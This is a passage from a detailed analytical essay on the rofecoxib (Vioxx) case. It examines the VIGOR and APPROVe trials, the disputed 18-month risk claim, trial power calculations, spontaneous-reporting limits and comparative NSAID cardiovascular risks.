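The defence of the cut-off is less convincing. Fixing a date in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from ending the count when the result suits them. The fixed date explains why the main analysis left out the three cases, but not why the paper never mentioned them. Using different dates also allowed more time to count the drug's benefit than its harm. In a written reply to Pharmaceutical Executive, the editors said the paper should have covered stomach and heart events about equally and included "even unanticipated" harms that mattered to patients.

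The three cases mattered more to a claim about who was at risk. Bombardier and colleagues had pointed out that 4% of the patients were not taking aspirin even though their history of heart disease or stroke called for it, and that these patients had 38% of the heart attacks. They wrote that the difference in heart attacks between the drugs was not significant among the other patients. A doctor could have concluded that rofecoxib was safe for patients who did not need aspirin and for those who needed it and took it.

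All three missing heart attacks occurred in patients who did not need aspirin by those criteria. Adding them changed the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and raised the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.0. The new interval, 0.91 to 12.78, includes 1, so the difference was still not statistically significant. But it was already a mistake to read the original result as reassuring, because its interval extended to a tenfold risk. Li found a relative risk of 1.89 (1.03 to 3.45) for all thrombotic events in this group.

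The editors were also partly at fault. They accepted a paper about safety that gave no counts of heart attacks, and they waited almost five years to act after learning of the missing cases. James Wright told CMAJ that they should have acted in February 2001. He was an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, but the dates support his criticism. Berman reports that the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the paper, mostly to Merck, for roughly $700,000 to $840,000.

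### The FDA's response

Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA on 29 June 2000 to support its request for a new label. The agency's reviewers recognised the heart problem. One of them, Li, found "clear evidence" that rofecoxib at 50 mg carried a higher risk of serious cardiovascular events than naproxen. Blood pressure problems led 28 patients to stop taking rofecoxib and 6 to stop taking naproxen. Li also warned against generalising from a high dose and a single comparison drug, a caution that applied equally to the stomach benefit and the harm.

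The FDA's outside advisers met on 8 February 2001. By Berman's account, they agreed that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach, and Nissen asked whether the heart result reflected a very low rate on naproxen or a very high one on rofecoxib. Nissen thought naproxen had given at least some protection, because its rate resembled the rate among aspirin users in another trial. The acting chair, Nigel Harris, cautioned that those figures were weaker evidence than what the committee had reviewed. Nissen also asked whether rofecoxib was riskier than placebo and whether low-dose aspirin could cancel the risk. The committee could not answer either question. Even if aspirin did cancel the risk, it could undo some of rofecoxib's benefit to the stomach.

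Berman blames the committee for playing down the danger, and notes that seven of its ten invited experts had disclosed interests that the FDA judged acceptable. He goes too far in claiming that Vioxx would not have been approved had the committee or the journal acted differently, because the FDA had already approved it in 1999. The committee described the uncertainty fairly but failed to press for the trial that would have resolved it. When members discussed whether more studies were needed, one replied that further studies are always warranted, which is true of any drug and did not make this question a priority.

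The heart precaution was added to the label on 11 April 2002, more than 21 months after Merck's submission. But the label also included two placebo-controlled studies that had found no difference in thrombotic events, and Merck stressed these studies at a press conference the next day, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002). Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Class Labeling From Vioxx/Celebrex Data Proposed By FDA Consultant* noted that the new label would let Merck discuss heart risk alongside the stomach benefit and the newly approved use in rheumatoid arthritis.

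The label could reasonably report both results, since they came from different comparisons and the FDA did not know which explanation was correct. But doctors had to weigh a fivefold difference from naproxen against no visible difference from placebo, and the FDA did not require Merck to run a trial to resolve the conflict. The answer came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial that Merck was already running for another purpose.

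## What did the APPROVe trial find, and did the risk begin only after 18 months?

In APPROVe, patients on 25 mg of rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and other thrombotic events as patients on placebo. Merck and the trial's investigators at first reported that the risk rose only after 18 months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* removed that claim in 2006, and nobody has shown exactly when the risk began.

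### A trial in people with bowel polyps

APPROVe tested whether rofecoxib could prevent adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. Adenomas often contain extra COX-2, and people who regularly take NSAIDs seem to develop fewer of them. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the trial's cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Between February 2000 and November 2001, doctors at 108 centres in 29 countries enrolled 2,586 people aged 40 or over who had recently had an adenoma removed. They randomly assigned 1,287 to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to placebo, each for three years.

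The patients did not need a painkiller, so researchers could ask them to take a placebo for that long. Their average age was 59. The trial excluded people who had had a heart attack in the past year or a stroke in the past two, and people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Everyone first took a placebo for six weeks, and only those who took at least 80% of their tablets entered the trial. At first the trial also excluded people on low-dose aspirin, but after the VIGOR results came out, the organisers let them make up as much as a fifth of the total.

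Merck had planned to study heart risk in APPROVe and to pool the events with those from two other placebo-controlled trials. Independent specialists confirmed thrombotic events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The difference of 0.72 means about one more patient had an event for every 140 who took the drug for a year.

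Most of the difference came from heart attacks (21 against 9) and ischemic strokes (11 against 6). Ten patients died in each group, but with so few deaths the trial could not rule out a doubling of mortality.

Naproxen could not explain this result, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it, but it may still have contributed to the difference in VIGOR. The heart attack counts in APPROVe give a relative risk of about 2.5 against placebo. If the relative risk was the same at the 50 mg dose used in VIGOR, naproxen would have had to prevent about half of heart attacks to produce the fivefold difference there, or fewer if the higher dose did more harm.

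APPROVe also partly answered a question Nissen had asked the FDA's advisers in 2001, whether low-dose aspirin could cancel the risk. Merck's 2005 briefing for those advisers, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, gives a relative risk of 2.04 among patients who were taking aspirin when they enrolled and 1.93 among the rest. These figures show no sign that aspirin protected patients, but the interval for aspirin users was wide, from 0.70 to 5.96. Other subgroups were even less informative. Among patients who already had symptomatic artery disease, the relative risk was 9.59, with an interval from 1.36 to 416.

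Rofecoxib did prevent some adenomas. In Merck's preliminary analysis of the patients most prone to them, adenomas came back within three years in 41% of those on the drug and 55% of those on placebo.

### From the safety board to the withdrawal

An outside safety board, which could see which patients were on the drug, reviewed the results about every six months. The trial had no formal rule for when to stop. The board twice asked that doctors be reminded to monitor blood pressure. On 17 September 2004, it recommended that patients stop taking the tablets.

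This recommendation went first to the committee that ran the study, as the trial's protocol required. The committee agreed and told Merck on the evening of Thursday 23 September. A week later, patients were told to stop treatment and Merck announced it was withdrawing the drug worldwide. In its briefing, Merck said it did so because the data had raised questions and other treatments were available.

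Trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate it, since they are more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. This is a minor concern for APPROVe, because it stopped only about two months before its planned end, and by then 1,857 patients had completed three years of treatment.

### Where the figure of 18 months came from

The claim that the risk began only after 18 months came from the trial's Kaplan–Meier curves, which stayed close together until about that time and then separated. Bresalier and colleagues analyzed the data from before and after that point separately.

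| Months since the start | Events on rofecoxib (rate per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

Rofecoxib seemed to become dangerous after 18 months largely because the rate on placebo fell, from 1.13 to 0.38. The rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. The fall on placebo accounts for two-thirds of the increase in the gap between the groups. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk after 18 months would have been 1.5 instead of 4.45. Merck's own briefing attributed the later difference mainly to "a relative flattening of the placebo curve".

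The two-thirds fall in the placebo event rate is odd, because the risk of a heart attack normally rises with age. Some of the fall may be real, since the most vulnerable patients may have had their heart attacks early or left the trial. Chance probably played a part too. If the placebo rate had been constant, about one trial in 90 would have had 20 or more of the 26 events in the first half. That would be fairly strong evidence against chance if the authors had fixed the dividing point beforehand. But they chose the 18-month mark after seeing the curves, and searching for the place where two curves separate turns up unusual splits much more often than that.

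If rofecoxib had multiplied the hazard by 1.92 throughout the trial, the 42 events in the first half would have split, on average, into 27 on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo, and the 30 in the second half into 19 and 11. The actual splits were 22 to 20 and 24 to 6. The first was more even than expected and the second less even, but the confidence interval for each period includes 1.92. If the drug had instead been harmless for the first 18 months, the first 42 events would have split about evenly, as they did. We therefore can't use the first-half results to distinguish a constant increase in risk from one that began only after 18 months.

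Comparing the two halves of the trial gives some support to a change in relative risk over time. If the relative risk were constant, estimates as different as 1.18 and 4.45 would arise about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the 18-month dividing point as fixed in advance, so it overstates the evidence.

### The correction of June 2006

The authors also had a formal test. Their main analysis assumed proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio of the two groups' hazards stays the same over time. To check the assumption, a statistician can let the ratio vary according to the formula

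hazard ratio at time t = exp(b + c × g(t)),

where g(t) is a chosen function of time. If c is zero, the ratio is constant. The P value is the probability of getting an estimate of c at least as far from zero as the one observed if its true value is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

The answer depends partly on the choice of g. With linear time, the step from month 18 to month 36 counts 18 times as much as the step from month 1 to month 2. With the logarithm of time, the two steps count equally because each doubles the time elapsed. The paper's methods section specified the logarithm, but the P value the paper reported, 0.01, came from a test with linear time. With the logarithm, P was 0.07.

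Merck announced the mistake in late May 2006, and the journal published a correction on 26 June. The authors now said that the 18-month separation was based on "visual inspection" of the curves and that the test had not reached statistical significance, according to the text quoted in the blog post *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006). The journal deleted two statements about the 18-month delay and weakened two others, Prakash reported for NPR in *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction*.

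A P value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the relative risk changed over time, but it is not evidence that the relative risk was constant. Nissen therefore goes too far in HealthDay's *Journal corrects Vioxx article to reflect short term heart risk* (2006) when he claims that the corrected paper shows "there is no delay in the risk". Drazen, the journal's editor, was more careful, telling Reuters that it was not possible to tell when the risk rose.

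The original P value would not have established the 18-month figure either. A low P value in this test is evidence that the relative risk changed during the trial, but it doesn't show when. A risk that began in the first week and grew steadily could produce the same result.

### Patients who stopped taking the tablets

A more serious problem was that the 2005 analysis counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days after a patient's last dose. If someone stopped taking rofecoxib in month 5 and had a heart attack in month 7, the analysis left it out.

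This matters more because patients left the two groups at different rates and for different reasons. In the rofecoxib group, 32% of patients stopped treatment early, compared with 25% on placebo. High blood pressure led 25 patients to stop taking rofecoxib and 7 to stop taking placebo. The groups already differed at six months, when the number of patients still under observation had fallen by 12% in the rofecoxib group and by 8% in the placebo group.

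Stephen Lagakos, the journal's statistical consultant, warned that these early departures could have biased both the curves and the estimated relative risk, according to HealthDay. For example, rofecoxib might raise blood pressure most in people who are already prone to heart attacks. If many of them stopped taking it, the patients who remained would be healthier than the group that started. Equally vulnerable people on placebo would not have that reason to stop, so their heart attacks would still be counted. The two groups could then have similar event rates for a while even if the drug was doing harm. Lagakos concluded that the data did not show that shorter courses of rofecoxib were safe, according to Physician's First Watch, a news service of the journal's publisher.

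The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count events in all randomised patients, whether or not they are still taking the tablets. This preserves the fair comparison that randomisation created. But if the harm ends with the last dose, the later months add only background events and make the drug look safer than it is. Neither method suits every purpose, but the 14-day limit was a clear weakness in a dispute about early harm.

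In May 2006 Merck gave the FDA results that included events after patients had stopped treatment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the new graph showed more events on rofecoxib than on placebo from about the fourth month. Nissen wrote in a letter to the journal that the curves began to separate within four to six months. Two of the trial's investigators, Robert Bresalier and John Baron, replied that the extra data had not been available when they published the first paper.

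Nissen's reading has the same weakness as Merck's. Both judged when the risk began by where two curves separate, and the early difference on the new graph was not statistically significant. The new graph did show that the apparent 18-month delay depended on which events the researchers counted.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), by Baron and colleagues, reported the full follow-up. They tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment ended, and obtained data on heart problems for 84%. Their main outcome combined non-fatal heart attacks and strokes with deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes. It occurred in 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time. Baron and colleagues thought the data were compatible with an early increase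 in risk, but warned that the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when it began and ended, as MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports.

### Merck's defence and the lawsuits

Merck stood by the 18-month figure. Smith reports in *Merck corrects Vioxx study description, but results unchanged* that Peter Kim, the president of Merck's research laboratories, said the company had only misdescribed a statistical method and that the trial's results and conclusion stood. Merck called the *Wall Street Journal*'s reading of the new data "not scientifically appropriate", and repeated its position after the medical journal's correction.

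Kim was right that the mistake did not change any event count or the overall relative risk. But it weakened the conclusion about timing, because the paper had presented the faulty test as confirmation. Without that test, the conclusion depended on the shape of the curves and a dividing point chosen afterwards.

Merck's better argument was that the results from the first 18 months of APPROVe were consistent with those from the company's earlier trials. The early data from the Alzheimer's trials are evidence against a large early risk at 25 mg, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

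The 18-month cut-off mattered in court because many of the people suing Merck had taken Vioxx for less time than that. If the risk began only after 18 months, the drug could not have caused their heart attacks. Merck used this argument, and according to Prakash the wording in the journal had strengthened it. Nissen called the cut-off the company's main legal defence. By the time Merck announced its mistake, it faced at least 11,500 lawsuits. Five had gone to trial. Merck had won two and lost two, and the other had ended in a split verdict.

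The argument had not always worked even before the correction. A Texas jury had awarded $32 million to the family of a 71-year-old man who took Vioxx for less than a month, HealthDay reported. The correction weakened Merck's defence, but a patient who had a heart attack after three weeks still needed evidence that the drug raises the risk that early.

### Harm within the first year

The best such evidence for the 25 mg dose comes from VICTOR, a British trial of whether rofecoxib could stop bowel cancer from returning after surgery. Its organisers planned to enrol 7,000 patients and treat them for two or five years, but had recruited only 2,434 when Merck withdrew the drug. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues (2007) reported in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* that half the patients on rofecoxib had by then taken it for 7.4 months or less.

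During treatment and the 14 days after it, 15 patients on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo had a confirmed thrombotic event, a relative risk of 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86). Only about one patient in six was still under observation at 18 months, so nearly all the information came from the first 18 months, when rofecoxib was supposedly harmless.

However, this result is fragile, because only 21 patients had events and more people in the rofecoxib group had diabetes. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the relative risk fell to 2.41 and its confidence interval included 1. For the narrower outcome of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, the count was 9 patients against 6.

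Kerr and colleagues acknowledged that VICTOR also could not show how the risk changed over time. But according to Patient Care Online's *Vioxx trouble started early and stayed late*, Nissen said that the curves separated almost from the first day and that the risk then grew. With so few events, the shape of the curves is weak evidence for either claim. The median time on treatment before an event was 157 days in the rofecoxib group, but that is also a poor guide to when the risk began, because most patients did not take the drug for long.

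Combining the first 18 months of APPROVe with VICTOR gives a relative risk of about 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.5. The calculation is crude because it includes a small amount of VICTOR data from after 18 months. The result suggests some early harm at 25 mg but does not rule out no harm.

Topol went further in 2006, saying that four other trials showed a risk of heart attack from the early weeks. They included VICTOR, VIGOR and the 12-week ADVANTAGE trial. VIGOR and ADVANTAGE compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so an early difference in those two could partly be due to naproxen lowering the risk.

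APPROVe itself provided firmer evidence of one kind of early harm. Doctors reported heart failure or fluid in the lungs in 17 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 4.61 (1.50 to 18.83). The curves for the two groups separated at about five months, and blood pressure was higher on rofecoxib by the fourth week. The drug was therefore not harmless to the heart during the first 18 months. These results don't establish when clots became more common, because heart failure is not a thrombotic event and the specialists did not review the heart failure cases.

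When Bresalier and colleagues took patients' blood pressure into account, the relative risk of a thrombotic event fell only from 1.92 to 1.87, so higher blood pressure does not seem to explain the heart attacks.

Studies of ordinary prescribing included far more heart attacks than any of these trials. McGettigan and Henry (2011), in *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, reviewed studies that compared people taking NSAIDs with people who were not. Of the seven studies that reported on new users of rofecoxib, five found a higher cardiovascular risk within 30 days.

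Most of the studies did not adjust for smoking, weight or aspirin bought without a prescription. Some people may also take a painkiller for the first symptoms of the illness that leads to their heart attack. Three of four studies of ibuprofen and three of four of diclofenac also found a raised risk within 30 days. This could be because several NSAIDs act quickly, because the studies share a bias, or both.

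The studies also differ on how the risk changed with time on rofecoxib. Bresalier and colleagues describe one in people aged 65 or over in which the risk was higher during the first 90 days but not afterwards. Another found the opposite pattern, with a relative risk of 0.82 during the first three months and 1.85 from three months to a year. Neither study shows an 18-month delay.

### Did the risk continue after the last dose?

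A direct effect on clotting should have ended soon after the last dose, but plaque in the arteries could leave some lasting risk. The table shows how the results of APPROVe and VICTOR changed when researchers included events that occurred after treatment ended.

| Trial and outcome | Events counted | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe, heart attack, stroke or death* | Up to 14 days after the last dose | 34 | 18 | 2.06 (1.16 to 3.64) |
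| APPROVe, heart attack, stroke or death* | Including later follow-up | 59 | 34 | 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73) |
| VICTOR, any thrombotic event | Up to 14 days after the last dose | 15 | 6 | 2.66 (1.03 to 6.86) |
| VICTOR, any thrombotic event | Including two years after the trial closed | 21 | 14 | 1.50 (0.76 to 2.94) |

*Deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes.

The later follow-up in APPROVe added 25 patients with events in the rofecoxib group and 16 in the placebo group. In the first year after treatment, the risk was higher among former rofecoxib users, but not significantly. Part of the difference could be because more people stopped taking rofecoxib early than placebo, and so spent longer off treatment.

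VICTOR, by contrast, suggests that the risk did not last after treatment. In that period, another 6 patients in the rofecoxib group and another 8 in the placebo group had thrombotic events. Kerr and colleagues cautioned that doctors may have reported fewer events once the trial had closed. The two trials therefore leave open whether the risk lasted.

The Alzheimer's trials provide more worrying evidence. Researchers continued to record deaths after patients had stopped taking the tablets (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008). In one trial, 17 people in the rofecoxib group and 5 in the placebo group died of any cause more than 14 days after their last dose. A letter in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* later reported a doubling of cardiovascular risk during follow-up off the drug, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*.

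Comparisons that begin after people stop taking a drug can mislead, because randomisation makes the groups similar at the start of a trial but not when patients stop treatment. If side effects led frail people to stop taking rofecoxib, former rofecoxib users could be sicker than former placebo users even if the drug had done no lasting damage. The patients in these trials were also older and frailer than most people who took Vioxx. So a lasting risk is plausible, but its size and duration are unknown, and the 14-day limit was a poor way to look for it.

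### One effect or two?

The different results might partly reflect the dose. In *Pharmacologically Pertinent Period of Effect (PPPE)*, Suissa and LeLorier argue that the period in which a drug causes harm need not match the period in which a person takes it. They propose that 50 mg of rofecoxib had two effects, an immediate one on clotting and a slower one on plaque. At 25 mg, they see no immediate effect but think a slower one is possible.

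This would explain why the curves in VIGOR separated within months and those in APPROVe apparently did not. It also fits the weak results at 25 mg in studies of ordinary prescribing. Of the nine analyses at that dose that Suissa and LeLorier collected, three were barely statistically significant and the other six were not significant. The studies found much higher risks at 50 mg.

The argument for an immediate effect at 50 mg is fairly strong, although VIGOR's comparison with naproxen probably exaggerated the effect. The argument that 25 mg had no immediate effect is weaker. Suissa and LeLorier cite the failed test of proportional hazards as confirmation of the 18-month pattern, using the P value that the journal had corrected. They do not discuss VICTOR, which found an excess of events at 25 mg after much shorter treatment.

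They also give too much weight to the number of studies that missed statistical significance. Several small studies can each be inconclusive but show a clear effect when combined. When McGettigan and Henry combined 16 studies with information on dose, the relative risk was 1.37 (1.20 to 1.57) at 25 mg or less and 2.17 (1.59 to 2.97) at higher doses. Chance could not easily explain the increase at the lower doses, though it is small enough that bias could.

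The evidence supports a harmful effect within months at 50 mg. At 25 mg, a modest increase in risk during the first year is more likely than none, and the relative risk may have grown with longer use. Nobody has shown that either dose was safe for 18 months, or that 25 mg raised the risk of a heart attack from the first day. With 20 placebo events in the first 18 months, APPROVe could easily have missed an early risk at 25 mg. The three years it took to reveal the danger were the length of the trial.

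## Why is extra risk of a common disease hard to see?

The APPROVe trial found a relative risk of 1.92 for thrombotic events on 25 mg of rofecoxib. For every 1.92 events in patients on the drug, 1 would have happened without it, so the drug accounts for 0.92/1.92, or 48%, of the events. That is about 22 of the 46 patients in the rofecoxib group who had an event.

Nobody can tell which 22 were due to rofecoxib, because a clot caused by the drug looks like any other clot, and heart attacks are common at the age when people take arthritis drugs. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, the FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman (2005) recommended taking the related drug valdecoxib off the market, pointing to seven reported deaths from skin reactions. Those reactions, by contrast, are so rare and distinctive that a few cases were enough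 to cast suspicion on valdecoxib.

The 48% figure includes only the additional events. Rofecoxib may also have brought forward some heart attacks that would have happened later in the trial anyway. These add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the drug may have played a part in more than 22 cases.

An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the extra risk. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year, with the same event rates as in APPROVe. The doctor should expect 1.5 events, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The chance of seeing two or more is 44% with the drug and 18% without it. More than one in five doctors with 100 patients on the drug would see no events that year.

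### How many events a trial needs

A trial can reveal the extra risk by comparing groups, but only if enough patients have events. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

The number of events needed follows from the approximate formula for a confidence interval. If two groups of equal size have D events in total, split fairly evenly, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is about √(2/D + 2/D), or 2/√D. A result is statistically significant if the measured logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value were exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, chance would leave half of all trials short of significance. For 80% of trials to reach it, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away. Setting ln RR equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√D and solving for D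 gives

D = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)².

This is Schoenfeld's 1983 formula, which Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives in a similar way. The formula does not include the number of patients, who matter only because some of them will have events.

For a doubled risk, the formula gives 65 events. At APPROVe's placebo rate of 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, the drug group would have 1.56, and the average across the two groups would be 1.17. Observing 65 events would take about 5,600 patient-years, or about 11,000 patients followed for six months each. The table shows the same calculation for other relative risks.

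| True relative risk | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Patients needed in a six-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 65 | 5,600 | 11,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 20,000 | 39,000 |
| 1.3 | 456 | 51,000 | 102,000 |
| 1.1 | 3,450 | 420,000 | 840,000 |

APPROVe had 72 events in 6,386 patient-years, just enough to give it a good chance of detecting a doubling of risk. This was partly luck, since its designers had not chosen its size for that purpose (Walker, 2018, *Are All Oral COX-2 Selective Inhibitors the Same?*). If rofecoxib had raised the risk by 30%, a trial of that size would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the increase.

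Merck's comparison of rofecoxib with placebo before approval was far weaker. It had 18 events, and patients on rofecoxib contributed more than three-quarters of the patient-years. Unequal groups make a comparison less efficient, so this one would have needed about 90 events for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. With 18, the chance was roughly one in four.

The same number of extra events is harder to detect when the background rate is higher, because the background then varies more by chance. In APPROVe, the excess was 7.2 events per 1,000 patient-years over a background of 7.8, and detecting it takes about 6,500 patient-years. Over a background of 50 per 1,000, the same excess would be a relative risk of only 1.14, and detecting it would take about 32,000 patient-years. If a drug doubles every patient's risk, however, a high background rate makes the harm easier to detect, because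 events accumulate faster. A trial in people with a placebo rate of 2% a year would then need only about 2,200 patient-years.

### What more patients cannot reveal

The formula assumes proportional hazards. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* warns users to check this assumption first because a delayed effect invalidates the calculation.

Comparing two ways of collecting 6,000 patient-years shows why. One pools twelve six-month trials with 1,000 patients each, and the other is a single three-year trial with 2,000 patients. In both cases half the patients take the drug, and the background rate is 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. The table shows the expected number of heart attacks, ignoring dropouts, and the approximate chance of a statistically significant excess on the drug.

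| Effect of the drug on the hazard | Twelve short trials: drug, placebo | Chance of a significant excess | One long trial: drug, placebo | Chance of a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it throughout | 60, 30 | 87% | 60, 30 | 87% |
| Raises it steadily, from no effect at the start to triple at three years | 35, 30 | 9% | 60, 30 | 87% |
| No effect for a year, then multiplies it by 2.5 | 30, 30 | 2.5% | 60, 30 | 87% |
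| Triples it for six months, then no effect | 90, 30 | Over 99% | 40, 30 | 22% |

The two designs are equally good if the drug doubles the hazard throughout. But if the harm is delayed for a year, the short trials cannot detect it, and the 2.5% is just the rate of false alarms. Enrolling ten times as many patients would only narrow the confidence interval, to about 0.85 to 1.17, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of long-term safety.

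The long trial can miss a danger that exists only at first, because most of its patient-years come after the danger has passed and dilute the difference. An analyst could look at the first six months separately, where the expected counts are 15 and 5, but the chance of a significant result would be only slightly better than even. The analyst would also need to choose that period before seeing the data, to avoid the problem that arose with APPROVe's 18-month mark.

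Real painkillers may differ in this way. EMA's *Assessment report for diclofenac containing medicinal products (systemic formulations)* (2013) describes a Danish study of 83,677 people who had survived a first heart attack. Compared with periods without an NSAID, the risk of death was 3.5 times as high during the first week on diclofenac and about twice as high after 90 days. On rofecoxib, it was almost unchanged in the first week (1.04 times), 2.6 times as high in the second, and 1.6 times as high after 90 days. The researchers had no data on smoking or blood pressure, and doctors may have prescribed diclofenac to people who were already getting worse, so the first-week figure for diclofenac could be misleading. These patients were also far more vulnerable than those in APPROVe. Still, the raised risk in the second week on rofecoxib makes it unlikely that the harm takes 18 months to appear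 in everyone.

### Why doctors' reports did not expose the harm

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which doctors or patients voluntarily describe a suspected side effect. Far more people take a drug after approval than in any trial, so these reports can reveal very rare injuries. But a doctor or patient has to suspect the drug, and when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor already has several other likely explanations.

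The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows what share of events goes unreported. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious side effects go unreported. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year, and 7,800 of them would have had a thrombotic event without it. If doctors report 5% of events, they will file 390 reports for a harmless drug and about 750 for a drug with rofecoxib's relative risk. If they become more suspicious of the harmless drug and report 10% of events, they will file 780 reports for it, about as many as for the drug that nearly doubles the risk.

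Analysts try to get around this by comparing drugs. They divide the share of a drug's reports that involve heart attacks by the same share for other drugs. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to the World Health Organization's international database and counted a signal when the lower end of the ratio's 90% interval reached 2.

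For rofecoxib, that happened in the last quarter of 2004, just after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The figure rose from 2.94 then to 48 by the third quarter of 2006, although Vioxx had been off the market for almost two years. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 93% had occurred before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. Patadia and colleagues attribute the surge to publicity and suggest that lawsuits may have contributed.

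Their search may have missed earlier reports, because the published list of search terms includes "acute myocardial infarction" and two less common terms but not plain "myocardial infarction". *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, another analysis of such reports, found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. Doctors filed most of the early reports, and reports from lawyers increased after VIGOR was published.

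So the reports before the withdrawal may have contained a signal, but it would have been hard to interpret. Heart attacks and strokes also dominated the reports for celecoxib, which doctors prescribed to similar patients. This could mean that both drugs cause heart attacks, or only that older people with arthritis have many of them. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that small increases in common harms are "impossible to detect" from spontaneous reports. That is too strong if "detect" includes raising a suspicion, but the reports could not have shown whether the suspicion was correct.

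### Diclofenac and other older NSAIDs

Diclofenac went on sale in Japan in 1974, according to *Pharmacological Evaluation and Preliminary Pharmacokinetics Studies of a New Diclofenac Prodrug*. When Merck withdrew Vioxx 30 years later, regulators still had no long placebo-controlled trials to show whether diclofenac harmed the heart. Jenkins and Seligman found that most older NSAIDs also lacked such trials. They warned that decades of use were not evidence of safety, and recommended a prominent heart warning on all prescription NSAIDs while researchers gathered better data.

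Researchers eventually measured the risk by pooling trials. *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, 2013) combined 280 trials that compared an NSAID with placebo (124,513 participants) and 474 trials that compared one NSAID with another (229,296 participants).

Few of these trials compared diclofenac with placebo, so the collaboration worked out its risk indirectly:

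diclofenac against placebo = (COX-2 inhibitor against placebo) / (COX-2 inhibitor against diclofenac).

In the pooled placebo trials, COX-2 inhibitors as a group had a relative risk of 1.37 compared with placebo. VIGOR could not measure this because it had no placebo group. Direct comparisons found almost no difference in risk between COX-2 inhibitors and diclofenac, so diclofenac's relative risk also had to be close to 1.37. This method works only if the two sets of trials had similar patients and doses, and the collaboration judged that they did.

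The largest direct comparison was MEDAL, a set of three trials of diclofenac and the COX-2 inhibitor etoricoxib. Walker, an employee of celecoxib's maker Pfizer, reports that MEDAL recorded more than 640 thrombotic events and found a relative risk of 0.95 for etoricoxib against diclofenac (0.81 to 1.11). With 640 events, a standard error of 2/√D gives the same interval. MEDAL was large enough to rule out all but a small difference between the drugs, but it had no placebo group, so it could not show whether both were safe or both were harmful.

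The table gives the collaboration's results for high doses of the older drugs. "Vascular events" are non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from vascular disease. "Coronary events" are non-fatal heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease.

| Drug, compared with placebo | Vascular events | Coronary events | Serious stomach or upper-gut complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.66) | 1.76 (1.31 to 2.37) | 1.81 (1.17 to 2.81) |
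| Diclofenac | 1.41 (1.12 to 1.78) | 1.70 (1.19 to 2.41) | 1.89 (1.16 to 3.09) |
| Ibuprofen | 1.44 (0.89 to 2.33) | 2.22 (1.10 to 4.48) | 3.97 (2.22 to 7.10) |
| Naproxen | 0.93 (0.69 to 1.27) | 0.84 (0.52 to 1.35) | 4.22 (2.71 to 6.56) |

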